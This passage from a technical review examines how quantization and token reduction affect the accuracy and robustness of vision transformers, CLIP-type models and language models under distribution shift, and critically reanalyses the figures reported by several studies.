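The ResNet-50's accuracy fell by only 0.04 points on sketches and 0.15 under impulse noise. This is weak evidence about convolutional networks in general, because the method hardly compressed this one. Its reported size stayed at 90.03 MB on PACS and fell only from 97.79 to 91.02 MB on ImageNet, whereas DeiT-S shrank from 84.17 to 26.16 MB. Rounding only the final classification layer would save about as much as the ResNet-50 saved on ImageNet, so the convolutional layers probably kept their full precision.

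### Repairing the classifier

Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues propose a repair, called Recti-Q, that leaves the quantized network as it is and adds a small adapter just before its output. If u is the list of d features that the network passes to its classifier, and z_q the scores it gives to C classes, the new scores are

z = z_q + (α/r) · B(Au)

Matrix A reduces the features to r numbers, and matrix B turns those into a correction for each class. The constant α scales the correction. B starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing until training begins. With r = 64, the adapter adds 64 × (384 + 1,000) = 88,576 parameters to DeiT-S, about 0.34 MB.

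The adapter trains for five epochs on 5% of the clean ImageNet training images and on no corrupted images. An optional term in the training objective rewards matching the full-precision model's outputs. The adapter recovers nearly half of the lost accuracy under contrast changes but at most a tenth under noise. On the PACS sketches it recovers 1.17 of the 4.02 points lost. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues conclude that quantization distorts features in ways that a new classifier can partly correct, and that heavier rounding destroys information that no classifier can restore.

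On ResNet-50, quantization lowers accuracy under impulse noise by only 0.15 points, but the adapter then raises it from 19.68% to 27.04%. Most of that improvement can't come from undoing the effect of quantization. The same adapter might improve an uncompressed network too, which would explain some of the gain. Training the adapter on an uncompressed network would show how much of the gain comes from undoing the effect of quantization.

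### 8-bit CLIP-type models

Bouguerra and colleagues tested ten models that match images with text, including CLIP, SigLIP and CoCa. They quantized either the image encoder alone or both encoders, using eight post-training methods and eight that involve training. Weights had 8, 6 or 4 bits, and activations had 8. This produced about 8,640 quantized models and more than 700,000 evaluations. Methods that needed data used only 1,000 image-caption pairs. The team simulated the rounding in software, so the results concern accuracy and not speed.

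The robustness results cover only 8-bit models that had lost less than 2% of their accuracy on the unshifted dataset, in relative terms. Robustness rose by an average of 8.9% on CIFAR-10 images altered at severity 3 with Gaussian noise, defocus blur, or changes in brightness or contrast. It fell slightly on four natural shifts (ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and sketches).

The 8.9% rise is ambiguous because the paper defines its measure as the relative change in accuracy but labels the plotted results as changes in a "robustness gap". For a model that scores 90% on clean images and 70% on corrupted ones, a relative rise of 8.9% in accuracy under corruption would bring the second score to 76.2%, while shrinking the gap between the scores by 8.9% would bring it to only 71.8%.

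A model that improves under corruption without gaining clean accuracy has higher effective robustness. But some of the selected models did gain clean accuracy, and for those an ordinary rising line would also predict a gain under corruption. Such a line is enough to explain the slight losses on natural shifts. On the ImageNet-V2 line, a model with 70% clean accuracy that loses 2% of that accuracy should lose about 2.7% of its shifted accuracy.

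Bouguerra and colleagues also measured reliance on backgrounds with CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs with either common or unusual surroundings. They define the spurious gap as

(accuracy with common backgrounds − accuracy with unusual backgrounds) / accuracy with common backgrounds

The table shows how much each kind of quantization increased this gap, in percentage points.

| Method | 8-bit weights | 6-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
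|---|---|---|---|
| Simple post-training quantization | 2.6 | 2.8 | 12.5 |
| Quantization-aware training | 1.6 | 2.1 | 9.1 |
| Rotation with learned step sizes | −0.1 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

The best method rotates the activations before quantizing them, which spreads unusually large values over many dimensions. This reduces the largest value, so the quantizer can use a finer step. With 8- or 6-bit weights, this method had no statistically significant effect on the gap.

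Part of the increase for the other methods may come from lower overall accuracy. A hypothetical model that scores 80% with common backgrounds and 60% with unusual ones has a relative gap of 25%. If its score with common backgrounds drops 15 points to 65% and it follows a probit line of slope 1, its score with unusual ones drops to 42% and the relative gap grows by 10.4 points. Attributing the large increases at 4 bits to a greater reliance on backgrounds would first require a comparison with smaller or weaker uncompressed models.

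### The spectral account

Bouguerra and colleagues explain both the gains and the losses by the way rounding affects a network's features. They collect the features that the image encoder computes for ImageNet's validation images and use singular value decomposition to sort them into independent directions, from those that vary most across images to those that vary least. For each direction k, they measure

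signal-to-noise ratio = 10 · log₁₀(variance of the original feature / average squared quantization error)

If the error has a variance of 0.01 in every direction, a feature with variance 1 has a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels. A feature with variance 0.01 has a ratio of 0 decibels, so the error is as large as the signal. Rounding therefore preserves the strong directions and obscures the weak ones. On this account, the strong directions carry coarse properties such as overall shape, and the weak ones carry fine detail.

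A network that relies less on fine detail should lose less accuracy when noise or blur destroys that detail, which fits Miller and colleagues' theory of noise. The removal of weak features by rounding could also explain losses under other shifts. Recognizing an object in an unfamiliar style may require subtle features, and a strong background signal can survive rounding when a weak feature of the animal does not.

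Measurements support part of this account. The signal-to-noise ratio falls steadily from the strongest directions to the weakest, and rotation slows the fall. In a separate experiment on one CLIP model, quantized versions classified images more accurately than the original when using only the first eight directions, and less accurately when using only those beyond the 64th. Useful information seems to have moved into the strong directions.

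The link to robustness is less direct, because both experiments used clean ImageNet images and a direction along which features vary little need not correspond to fine detail in the image. A stronger test would be to remove the weak directions from a full-precision model and test it on noisy images. If the account is right, accuracy under noise should rise without any quantization.

### Calibrated ranges that no longer fit

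The spectral account concerns features near the network's output. In *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration*, Cha, Kwon and Lee (2026) examine how image corruption affects activation quantizers throughout the later layers. They quantize both the weights and activations of a larger vision transformer, ViT-B, without retraining, and average over all 15 corruptions at severity 5. The last two columns give the share of images that the full-precision model classifies correctly and the quantized one does not.

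| Bits for weights and activations | Clean | Corrupted | Newly wrong, clean | Newly wrong, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 84.3% | 55.6% | | |
| 8 and 8 | 84.1% | 54.4% | 1.1% | 3.8% |
| 6 and 6 | 82.7% | 47.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% |
| 4 and 4 | 82.9% | 47.3% | 3.2% | 11.9% |
| 3 and 3 | 76.8% | 28.4% | 10.2% | 29.7% |

A calibrated quantizer applies one step size to all the channels (separate features) that enter it. Corruption changes the channels by different amounts, and many vary less than they did on clean images. If a channel's spread falls to 71% of its calibrated value, the channel uses about 11 levels instead of 16, a loss of half a bit. With 6-bit quantization, about a fifth of the 21,504 channels lost at least that much.

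Corruption changed the size of the total rounding error by only −3.2% to +2.2%, and clipping became slightly rarer. But corruption cut the full-precision network's average margin, the gap between the scores of its top two classes, by 46%, so a rounding error of the same size changed the predicted class more often.

The margin explains why quantization lowers accuracy by more points under corruption, but a small margin would make a network sensitive to almost any damage, so it doesn't show that quantized models fall below the reference line. With 6 and 4 bits, the fall under corruption is 3.2 and 3.6 times the clean fall on the probit scale, which looks like a departure from the line if the slope is 2.3. But the clean scores come from only 5,000 images. Cha, Kwon and Lee also tested the models on 10,240 clean images and found larger losses, of 2.1 and 2.0 points. With those figures, the multiples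 shrink to 2.3 and 2.5, which leaves little or no departure from the line to explain.

The choice of quantizer mattered as much as the number of bits. With 6-bit weights and activations, one post-training method left 47.7% accuracy under corruption and another left 54.8%. The number of bits for activations also mattered far more than the number for weights:

- With 8 bits for both, accuracy under corruption was 54.4%.
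- With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, it was 54.1%.
- With 4 bits for both, it was 47.3%.

The version with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations comes closest to a matched comparison. It lost no clean accuracy on the 10,240 images but lost 1.5 points under corruption. That could be a small departure from the relation between clean accuracy and robustness, although an undetected clean loss of about 0.4 points would also explain it.

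Cha, Kwon and Lee correct the mismatch without labels or retraining. Just before each quantizer in the last four blocks of layers, they shift and rescale every channel part of the way back to the mean and spread it had on clean images:

x̂ = ½x + ½[(x − μₜ) · σₛ/σₜ + μₛ]

μₛ and σₛ come from the calibration images, and μₜ and σₜ come from a running average over the incoming images. A similar correction is applied at full strength to the classifier's input. With 6 bits, accuracy under corruption rises from 47.7% to 54.4%. With 3 bits, it rises from 28.4% to 36.0%, and clean accuracy barely changes.

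The same correction raises the full-precision model by 3.8 points, so not all of the gain comes from repairing quantization damage. The 6-bit model trails the full-precision one by 7.9 points without the correction and by about 5 when both have it. Comparing placements gives better evidence of mismatch. Rescaling can't restore distinctions that a quantizer has already erased, and at 3 bits, the correction within the last four blocks raised accuracy to 35.3% when applied before the quantizers but lowered it slightly, to 28.0%, when applied after them.

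### What could explain the disagreement

The DeiT-S losses and the CLIP gains differ in almost every experimental choice.

| | Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues | Bouguerra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | DeiT and ResNet-50, trained on the task | CLIP-type models, not trained on the task |
| Precision | 4-bit weights, full-precision activations | 8-bit weights and activations |
| Training after quantization | None | Brief training for half of the methods |
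| Corruptions | ImageNet-C at severity 5 | Four corruptions of CIFAR-10 at severity 3 |
| Results shown | The worst cases | Models that lost under 2% on clean data |

Precision probably accounts for much of the difference in the size of the effect. Cha, Kwon and Lee's 8-bit model lost only 1.2 points under severe corruption. But using fewer bits can explain why losses grow, not why 8-bit models would improve. Rounding activations as well as weights can't explain the improvement either, at least in ViT-B, where rounding the activations more coarsely caused most of the loss.

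Severity also matters, since the DeiT-S losses grew as the corruption became more severe. Using CIFAR-10 seems less likely to produce a gain by itself. Cha, Kwon and Lee tested a ViT-B fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 at severity 5, and its average accuracy under corruption fell steadily from 84.4% at 8 bits to 76.3% at 3 bits.

Selection affects both sets of results. In Bouguerra and colleagues' experiments on detecting unfamiliar images, only 48% of the 8-bit results and 12% of those with 4-bit weights met the same 2% limit. The gains they report therefore apply only to quantization that stays within that limit. Overall, post-training quantization reduced accuracy by more than 5% in 44% of evaluations, compared with 25% for methods with training. A team that checks clean accuracy before shipping a model would apply a similar filter, so the selected results are still relevant to practice.

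However, the filter alone doesn't explain the conflict, because the 4-bit DeiT-S lost only 1.1% of its clean accuracy in relative terms and would have passed. Its large losses more likely come from reporting only the most harmful corruptions.

Training after quantization is the most likely to produce an actual gain in robustness. However, Bouguerra and colleagues compare each quantized model with the original rather than with a full-precision copy trained on the same 1,000 image-caption pairs, so the training could have improved robustness without quantization. A model's spare capacity may also matter. Models that lost little accuracy when the researchers randomly deleted weights also lost little under post-training quantization (r = 0.91), and this tolerance depended on the training data as well as on model size.

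### Quantization-aware training for new domains

Some researchers use quantization to improve accuracy on new domains. Javed, Le and Salzmann (2025) argue in *QT-DoG* that rounding weights during training adds noise that steers the network towards flat minima, which are weight settings where small changes hardly affect the training loss. Earlier work links flat minima to better performance on new data.

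A short calculation shows why noise could have this effect. Rounding with step s gives each weight an error with variance of about s²/12. If the errors are independent with mean zero, the average loss near a minimum is approximately

loss with rounding ≈ loss without rounding + (s²/24) · (sum of the loss's curvatures)

Training that includes rounding therefore penalizes sharply curved minima, and a coarser grid penalizes them more.

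On PACS, adding the quantization method to CORAL, an existing technique for training on several domains, raised accuracy on new domains from 85.5% to 86.9%. On wildlife photographs from new locations, it raised accuracy from 47.1% to 50.6%. Results with a second technique, MixStyle, were similar, and the networks became 4.6 times smaller. These gains matter to a team deploying a model at a new site, but we can't tell from accuracy on new domains alone whether effective robustness rose or the models became better overall.

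Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Meets OOD*, found the opposite. They quantized weights and activations with a standard form of quantization-aware training and reported accuracy on familiar and new domains. The last column gives the fall in probit-transformed accuracy on the new domains divided by the fall on the familiar ones.

| Dataset | Bits | Familiar domains | New domains | Multiple |
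|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | Full precision | 62.04% | 40.95% | |
| DomainNet | 4 | 60.95% | 39.14% | 1.6 |
| DomainNet | 8 | 60.97% | 39.10% | 1.7 |
| OfficeHome | Full precision | 78.44% | 60.31% | |
| OfficeHome | 3 | 59.58% | 38.15% | 1.0 |
| PACS | Full precision | 96.42% | 85.29% | |
| PACS | 4 | 80.44% | 57.40% | 0.9 |

Quantization lowers accuracy on new domains, as Jiang and colleagues conclude, but on OfficeHome and PACS it lowers accuracy on familiar domains about as much on the probit scale, so a line with a slope near 1 would predict the losses. On DomainNet, the losses on new domains are larger multiples of the loss on familiar ones. These multiples are unreliable, because the loss on familiar domains is only about 1.1 points and varied by roughly 0.4 points between two training runs. The 8-bit networks also did no better on DomainNet than the 4-bit ones, which suggests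 that the extra training did more harm than the lower precision.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of *QT-DoG* to pre-training. *QT-DoG* used networks pre-trained on ImageNet's labels, which may already have learned much about the supposedly new domains. Jiang and colleagues used a network pre-trained without labels. When they switched to ImageNet pre-training, a 4-bit network's accuracy on PACS paintings rose from 51.07% to 76.51%.

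That very large effect shows that the outcome of quantization depends on the starting network. But it doesn't fully explain the gains in *QT-DoG* if the quantized and unquantized networks there shared the same pre-training. The studies also differ in whether they rounded only the weights, which may be important because ViT-B was so sensitive to rounded activations.

The two groups also disagree about whether quantization by itself produces flat minima. Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that standard quantization-aware training leads to sharper minima, and they add a term to the objective to favour flat ones. On DomainNet, this raised their 8-bit network's accuracy to 63.39% on familiar domains and 41.27% on new ones, slightly better than full precision on both. Both groups got their best results from training that favours flat minima.

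### Quantized language models

Studies of quantized language models usually compare performance on different tasks, such as mathematics and retrieval, and rarely compare performance on a task with performance on a shifted version of it. So there seems to be little direct evidence on whether quantization moves a language model off a line relating clean and shifted performance.

*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) gives some indirect evidence. Its experiment added random noise to the weights of six models to imitate rounding errors. It then measured how far each model's predictions had moved from the original's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

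KL = Σ p(t) · log(p(t)/q(t))

The sum runs over possible next tokens t. The original model gives each token probability p(t), and the altered model gives it q(t). The paper calls the change from p to q a distributional shift, but it is a shift in the model's outputs, not its input text.

All six models kept their original accuracy while the divergence stayed below 0.01. Above that, accuracy declined roughly in proportion to the divergence. Retrieval accuracy held up under the largest changes, while mathematics and code were more sensitive. A quantized model could therefore pass a retrieval test even if it has become worse at programming.

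The divergence can be measured without correct answers, so a team could measure it on unlabelled text from the intended use as well as on ordinary test text. If it were much larger on the new text, the team would have reason to collect labelled examples before relying on the clean score. However, the limit of 0.01 comes from standard benchmarks and may be too lenient for unfamiliar inputs, because if a language model's margins shrink under shift as ViT-B's did, the same change in its outputs would alter more of its answers.

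## Token reduction at high rates: why accuracy collapses

Token reduction does not change a network's weights, but removing too many tokens can lower accuracy by tens of points. Yang (2026), in *Why Training-Free Token Reduction Collapses*, argues that the reduction rate at which this happens depends on the network's depth and not on the data. If so, a team could measure that rate on clean images and rely on it under distribution shift.

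Yang's results support only part of this argument. When a method removes nearly all of a network's tokens, accuracy collapses on clean and shifted images alike. But when fewer tokens are removed, one large network loses about a point of accuracy or less on clean images but more than 5 points on corrupted ones.

### How ToMe merges tokens and EViT drops them

In each layer of a vision transformer, a feed-forward network follows self-attention and processes each token separately. ToMe works between the two and takes five steps:

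1. Split the tokens alternately into two sets, A and B.
2. Link each token in A to the most similar token in B.
3. Keep only the r links with the highest similarity.
4. Replace the tokens joined by each remaining link with their average.
5. Put the two sets back together.

ToMe measures similarity by the angle between the tokens' keys, which are vectors that self-attention has already computed. It weights the average by the number of patches each token stands for, so a token that stands for three patches gets three quarters of the weight when it merges with a token that stands for one. ToMe usually also adds the logarithm of each token's patch count to its attention score, so that a token standing for three patches counts as much as three identical tokens would.

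Liang, Ge and colleagues (2022) introduced EViT in *Not All Patches are What You Need*. In layers 4, 7 and 10 of DeiT-S, EViT averages the class token's attention over all heads and keeps a fixed share of the tokens that receive the most. It drops the rest or combines them into one token, weighted by attention. Haurum (2023), in *Which Tokens to Use*, found EViT a strong baseline on four image classification datasets.

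Both methods save compute because every later layer has fewer tokens to process. For N tokens with d features each, a layer needs about

12Nd² + 2N²d

multiplications. The second term is the cost of comparing tokens with one another. In DeiT-S, where N is 197 and d is 384, it makes up only 8% of the total, so halving the number of tokens roughly halves a layer's compute. According to *Token Merging*, removing 8 tokens per layer cuts DeiT-S's total compute by 26%, and removing 16 cuts it by half.

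In the table, EViT-style selection keeps a given share of tokens at each of the three layers where it is applied. The third column gives the accuracy of an already trained DeiT-S that drops the other tokens. The last column gives the accuracy of networks trained with EViT from the start, which combine the other tokens.

| Share kept each time | Left after three rounds | No retraining | Trained with EViT |
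|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| 90% | 73% | 79.7% | 79.8% |
| 70% | 34% | 78.5% | 79.5% |
| 60% | 22% | 76.8% | 78.9% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 73.8% | 78.5% |

Without retraining, accuracy falls faster as fewer tokens remain. Training with EViT prevents most of this drop, probably because the network adapts to having fewer tokens.

Merging tokens loses less information than dropping them. In *Token Merging*, a 24-layer network's accuracy fell from 85.96% to 84.25% when ToMe removed 98% of its tokens. Using attention to choose the same number of tokens to drop reduced accuracy to 79.48%, barely above the 79.22% from dropping them at random.

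### The collapse in seven networks

Yang tested four methods that need no training and rely on similarities between pairs of tokens: ToMe, ToFu, PiToMe and MCTF. ToFu, from *Token Fusion* (2023), combines merging with dropping. PiToMe, from *Accelerating Transformers with Spectrum-Preserving Token Merging* (2024), uses an energy score to order tokens before matching them. MCTF uses several criteria to select which tokens to combine.

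The tests covered seven networks with 12 to 40 layers and five datasets: ImageNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, sketches and ImageNet-C. Yang reports that on ViT-Large, which has 24 layers, all four methods lost 23 to 40 points as r rose from 9 to 11. That can't be right for PiToMe, which at r = 11 was only 18.2 points below the uncompressed network's 83.64%. At the same r, ToFu was 63.2 points below the uncompressed network, and ToMe and MCTF were each about 40 points below it.

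The table gives Yang's results for ToMe. The fourth column is the removal rate multiplied by the number of layers, and the last column compares the losses on the probit scale.

| Network | Layers | r | r × layers | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy | Probit fall on ImageNet-C, as a multiple of the clean fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 12 | 13 | 156 | 73.6 → 70.6% | 20.3 → 18.9% | 0.6 |
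| ViT-Base | 12 | 13 | 156 | 76.5 → 74.3% | 25.0 → 23.1% | 0.9 |
| DINOv3 | 40 | 4 | 160 | 87.5 → 87.0% | 65.4 → 59.8% | 5.3 |
| ViT-Large | 24 | 11 | 264 | 83.6 → 43.1% | 41.9 → 15.2% | 0.7 |
| DeiT-3-Large | 24 | 11 | 264 | 84.5 → 66.1% | 41.6 → 19.5% | 1.1 |
| DeiT-3-Base | 12 | 23 | 276 | 83.4 → 62.2% | 41.1 → 17.4% | 1.1 |
| DeiT-3-Small | 12 | 23 | 276 | 81.1 → 42.4% | 29.1 → 8.3% | 0.8 |

### A feedback model of the collapse

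Yang explains the sudden fall by feedback between layers. A poor merge produces a distorted token, which makes it harder for later layers to judge which tokens they can merge safely. Let Δ_l be the damage that has built up when an image reaches layer l, with none at the start. Removing r tokens there adds to it:

Δ_(l+1) = Δ_l + ε_l · r · δ

Here ε_l is the rate of distortion for each removal, and δ is the damage that the distortion does to later layers. Yang assumes that existing damage raises the rate of distortion in proportion:

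ε_l = ε₀ + αΔ_l

The constant ε₀ is the rate in an undamaged network, and α is the strength of the feedback. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

Δ_(l+1) = βΔ_l + ε₀rδ, where β = 1 + αrδ

Each layer therefore multiplies the existing damage by β and adds a fixed amount. After l layers, the total is

Δ_l = (ε₀/α)(β^l − 1)

If αδ is 0.02 and the network has 12 layers, the damage is 4.9 ε₀/α at r = 8 and 27.0 ε₀/α at r = 16. Doubling the removal rate therefore makes the damage more than five times as large.

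If accuracy collapses once the damage in a network with L layers reaches a threshold T, then β^L = 1 + αT/ε₀ at the critical rate. Taking logarithms, and using ln(1 + x) ≈ x for small x, gives

r_crit ≈ ln(1 + αT/ε₀) / (αδL)

The critical rate is therefore inversely proportional to depth if the other constants are the same for every network, so a network with twice as many layers should collapse at half the removal rate.

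Yang defines the critical rate as the lowest r that lowers accuracy by more than 5 points, and plots it against 1/L for the seven networks. Straight lines fit well, with an R² above 0.9. But the networks have only three depths (12, 24 and 40 layers), so many other decreasing curves would probably fit too.

### Depth or a shortage of tokens

In the model, the critical rate is inversely proportional to depth with or without feedback, so this scaling isn't evidence for feedback. If α is zero, the damage after L layers is ε₀rδL, and the critical rate is T/(ε₀δL).

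A simpler explanation is that the network runs out of tokens. If each of L layers removes r tokens, the 196 patch tokens of a standard 224-pixel image are used up at r = 196/L. In the table of ToMe results, the chosen rates would remove at most 160 tokens from the three networks with small losses in clean accuracy, and at least 264 from the four that collapsed, which is more than they have. ViT-Large at r = 11 has about 10 tokens left after 17 layers, so its last seven layers have very few to process.

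Earlier experiments also suggest that the number of remaining tokens matters. *Token Merging* increased r until tokens ran out, at r = 16 for networks with 12 layers and r = 8 for those with 24. Even then, its networks trained with labels on 224-pixel images all lost less than 5 points of accuracy. The three with 12 layers lost 4.2 to 4.7 points, and the one with 24 layers lost 2.3. With the same constants for every network, Yang's recurrence predicts slightly more damage in the deeper network because the feedback compounds over more layers. *Token Merging* suggests instead that deeper networks lose less accuracy because their features change more gradually from layer to layer.

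The rate at which accuracy collapses also depends on image size, so a critical rate based only on depth can hold, at most, for images of one size. *Token Merging* removed 40 tokens per layer (r = 40) from a 24-layer network that processes 512-pixel images and starts with 1,024 patch tokens. This lowered accuracy by only 0.26 points, although ViT-Large collapses at about r = 9 on small images. Yang found a similar result with video. After removing 92% of 1,568 tokens, all the methods kept 79.8% to 81.7% accuracy, compared with 81.3% for the uncompressed network. Yang attributes this to the larger number of tokens.

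Feedback could still make accuracy fall more steeply once few tokens remain. To test this, one could compare networks that end with the same number of tokens after different numbers of merging rounds. If feedback matters, the networks with more rounds should lose more accuracy.

### Whether the threshold depends on the data

For the four existing methods, Yang's fits have a slope of 161 on clean data and 203 on shifted data. If the lines pass through the origin, each critical rate is the slope divided by the number of layers.

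| Layers | Critical r, clean | Critical r, shifted | r that uses up 196 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 13.4 | 16.9 | 16.3 |
| 24 | 6.7 | 8.5 | 8.2 |
| 40 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 4.9 |

Yang calls the slopes proportionality constants but gives no intercepts, and the critical rates calculated without intercepts don't match the other results well. The calculated rate for ViT-Large is 6.7, but Yang puts its collapse at about r = 9. DINOv3 should have lost 5 points by r = 4 according to the calculation, but it lost no more than 1.1 with any of the four methods. An intercept of about 2.3 would correct the rate for ViT-Large, and would raise the others to 15.7 for 12 layers and 6.3 for 40. The critical rate would then no longer be strictly proportional to 1/L.

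The lines fitted to the clean and shifted thresholds have different slopes, so they cross at most once, whatever their unknown intercepts are. The fitted thresholds therefore differ for at least two of the three depths, though with seven networks some of the difference could be noise.

If the intercepts are similar, the threshold comes later under shift, although one would expect it earlier if shifted images are harder to process. Yang's 5-point rule probably causes this. A network with 80% accuracy crosses the limit after losing about 6% of its correct answers, whereas one with 20% accuracy has to lose 25%. On ViT-Small at r = 13, PiToMe lowers accuracy by 7.0 points on clean images but only 2.3 points on average across ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and sketches, so by this rule only the clean accuracy has collapsed. Relative to the original accuracy, the losses are nearly equal, at 9.5% on clean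 images and 10.8% on shifted ones.

ImageNet-C, which Yang leaves out of that average, is the clearest evidence against a fixed threshold. With DINOv3 at r = 4, the four existing methods lower accuracy by 0.5 to 1.1 points on clean images and by 5.6 to 11.0 points on ImageNet-C. The loss therefore exceeds the 5-point limit on corrupted images while it is still far below that limit on clean ones. *Less Is More -- Until It Breaks* (2026) found that in vision-language models, too, the gap between performance on clean and perturbed images widens as fewer tokens remain.

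With ToMe, DINOv3 also appears to fall below the reference line. Yang's three uncompressed ViTs suggest a probit slope of about 1.8 on ImageNet-C. At that slope, DINOv3's drop in clean accuracy with ToMe predicts 63.5% accuracy under corruption, 3.7 points more than it achieved. The comparison includes no smaller DINOv3, so the right slope for this network is uncertain. Yang's ImageNet-C scores are also much lower than other groups' scores for similar networks, which suggests that Yang used a different test procedure.

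The networks that collapsed don't show this extra loss. Their probit falls on ImageNet-C are only 0.7 to 1.1 times their clean falls, less than a line with a slope of 1.8 would predict. This comparison extends the line far below the accuracy of any uncompressed network in the set, but it suggests that a collapse is a general loss of accuracy, which a clean test would reveal. A clean test is more misleading for a network like DINOv3, whose clean accuracy hardly changes. Cha and colleagues found that at moderate rates, losses under shift also depend on which layers lose the tokens.

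### Ranking consistency and CATIS

Yang's second explanation for the collapse is that similarities between tokens become unreliable in deep layers. To measure this, Yang ranks all pairs of tokens by similarity, once in a clean image and once in a noisy copy. The ranking consistency is the rank correlation between the two orders, which is close to 0 if they are unrelated. In DeiT-3-Base, it falls from 0.88 in the first layers to 0.27 in the last.

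This shows that noise changes which tokens look most alike, but not that the changes cause the collapse. ToMe uses only a few of the most similar pairs among the 19,110 that 196 tokens can form. If deep-layer tokens are nearly identical, it may also matter little which ones merge. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *All You Need Are Random Visual Tokens?*, found that in the deeper layers of vision-language models, existing training-free methods choose tokens no better than chance. They suspect that the image tokens gradually lose their useful information, in which case better rankings couldn't help much.

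Yang argues that scoring tokens individually is more stable than scoring pairs, but under Yang's assumptions the average disturbance per score is only about twice as large for pairs. A disturbance to one token affects every pair that contains it, so the total disturbance grows with N² for pairs and with N for individual tokens. However, the total for pairs is spread over about N²/2 scores, and a ranking depends on the disturbance to each score, not on the total. This fits the measured difference, which is modest. Individual scores had a ranking consistency of 0.37 to 0.48 in deep layers.

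To test the diagnosis, Yang built a method called CATIS, which scores each token in two ways. The first score measures how unusual the token's features are:

score = ‖(z − μ)/σ‖

Here z is the token's list of features, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each feature over all tokens in the layer. The second score is the class token's attention to the token, adjusted for whether that attention is rising or falling from one layer to the next. CATIS combines the two scores and sorts the tokens into three groups. It protects tokens with high scores, may drop those with low scores, and merges similar tokens whose scores fall in between.

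At r = 11, CATIS keeps 81.0% accuracy on ViT-Large while cutting compute by 63%. The best of the other four methods keeps 65.5%. But CATIS still loses accuracy at higher rates. On DeiT-3-Small at r = 23, its accuracy is 58.2%, compared with 81.1% for the uncompressed network.

The clean result does not guarantee robustness either. On ViT-Large, CATIS loses 2.6 points on clean images and an average of 0.4 points across ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and sketches, but 8.1 points on ImageNet-C. On the probit scale, accuracy falls 2.1 times as much on ImageNet-C as on clean images, slightly more than the slope of 1.8 predicts.

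CATIS's gains seem to come mainly from protecting tokens rather than from scoring them individually. On DeiT-3-Large at r = 10, CATIS reached 77.3% clean accuracy. With the same scores but no protected group, accuracy was 27.0% when the method dropped tokens and 29.3% when it merged them. ToMe, which compares pairs of tokens, had 66.1% accuracy on the same network at the higher rate of r = 11. If unreliable pairwise scores were the main cause of the collapse, replacing them with individual scores should have helped more, even without a protected group.

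### Segmentation at equal compute

Image classification needs only one label per image, so a network can sometimes do it with very few tokens. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so lost detail is more likely to cause errors. *When Token Compression Breaks* (Nguyen and Cheung, 2026) compared token reduction with structural pruning on segmentation at roughly equal compute. All versions used DeiT-B as the encoder and were fine-tuned with their compression switched on.

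The tests used varied scenes from ADE20K and street scenes from Cityscapes, with 16 kinds of corruption at five severities. The score is mean intersection over union, which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes. CTS and ALGM are token-merging methods designed for segmentation, and NViT is a pruning method. The last row shows ToMe applied to a network already pruned with NViT. Each cell gives the clean score followed by the corrupted score, in percent.

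| Method, at 3.4 to 3.8 times less compute | ADE20K | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 47.2 / 35.6 | 78.3 / 63.3 |
| ToMe | 23.9 / 16.9 | 64.5 / 50.6 |
| ALGM | 42.9 / 30.2 | 73.2 / 57.2 |
| CTS | 42.2 / 32.7 | 73.8 / 61.0 |
| NViT | 45.3 / 32.9 | 76.8 / 58.8 |
| NViT and ToMe | 45.7 / 34.3 | 77.5 / 60.7 |

Accuracy on ADE20K collapses with ToMe even though the network was trained with it, so the collapse isn't limited to methods that skip training. At a milder setting, which reduced compute by a factor of 1.4, ToMe scored 46.9 on clean images and 35.4 on corrupted ones, almost the same as the uncompressed network.

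A shortage of tokens could explain this collapse too. Each ADE20K image gives 1,024 tokens, and the most aggressive setting removes 140 in each of 12 layers, which would leave none by the eighth layer. CTS merges tokens only in the first layer and ALGM only in the first and fifth, so they can reach the same compute while leaving more tokens for the final layers. Fewer rounds of merging would also mean less feedback, so these results also fit Yang's explanation.

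Nguyen and Cheung also copied each merged token back to all the positions it stood for, then measured how many independent directions the encoder's features use. This number fell with token reduction, most sharply for ToMe, but stayed stable with pruning. Copying one vector to many positions itself limits the number of independent directions, so the measurement confirms that detail is missing but doesn't show why.

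When ToMe collapses on ADE20K, its clean score falls by 49% and its corrupted score by 53%. The clean and corrupted losses differ more for the other methods. On Cityscapes, NViT loses 1.5 points on clean images and 4.5 on corrupted ones, while CTS loses 4.4 on clean images and 2.3 on corrupted ones. Choosing between them by clean score would therefore select NViT, which is the worse network for corrupted images. Each result comes from a single fine-tuned network, so differences of about a point may not be reliable.

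Pruning's advantage also depends on measuring compute instead of speed. NViT had to cut compute by a factor of 7.6 to run 3.7 times as fast as the original on ADE20K, and its scores fell to 41.0 and 26.9. Nguyen and Cheung suggest that pruning needs such a large cut because it keeps every token, whereas token reduction also passes fewer tokens to the decoder, the part of the network that produces the final map. NViT and ToMe together reached the same speed with scores of 45.2 and 33.9, the best of any method at that speed.

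## Token reduction at moderate rates: losses under corruption and where tokens are removed

Few teams would deploy a network at a removal rate that makes its accuracy collapse, because a test on clean data would reveal the problem. More typical rates cut compute by about a quarter and lower clean accuracy by less than a point, but they can lower accuracy under corruption by more. Cha and colleagues found that most of this loss under corruption disappears if the same method removes its tokens in later layers, which takes no extra compute and raises clean accuracy only slightly.

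In the earlier worked example with DeiT-S, removing 8 tokens per layer with ToMe lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5 by an average of 1.41 points. The loss ranged from 0.2 points under elastic distortion to 2.8 in fog. Token reduction changed the predicted class for 19.1% of the corrupted images, but the net loss was much smaller because many of these changes replaced one wrong answer with another or corrected an error.

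### The late schedule

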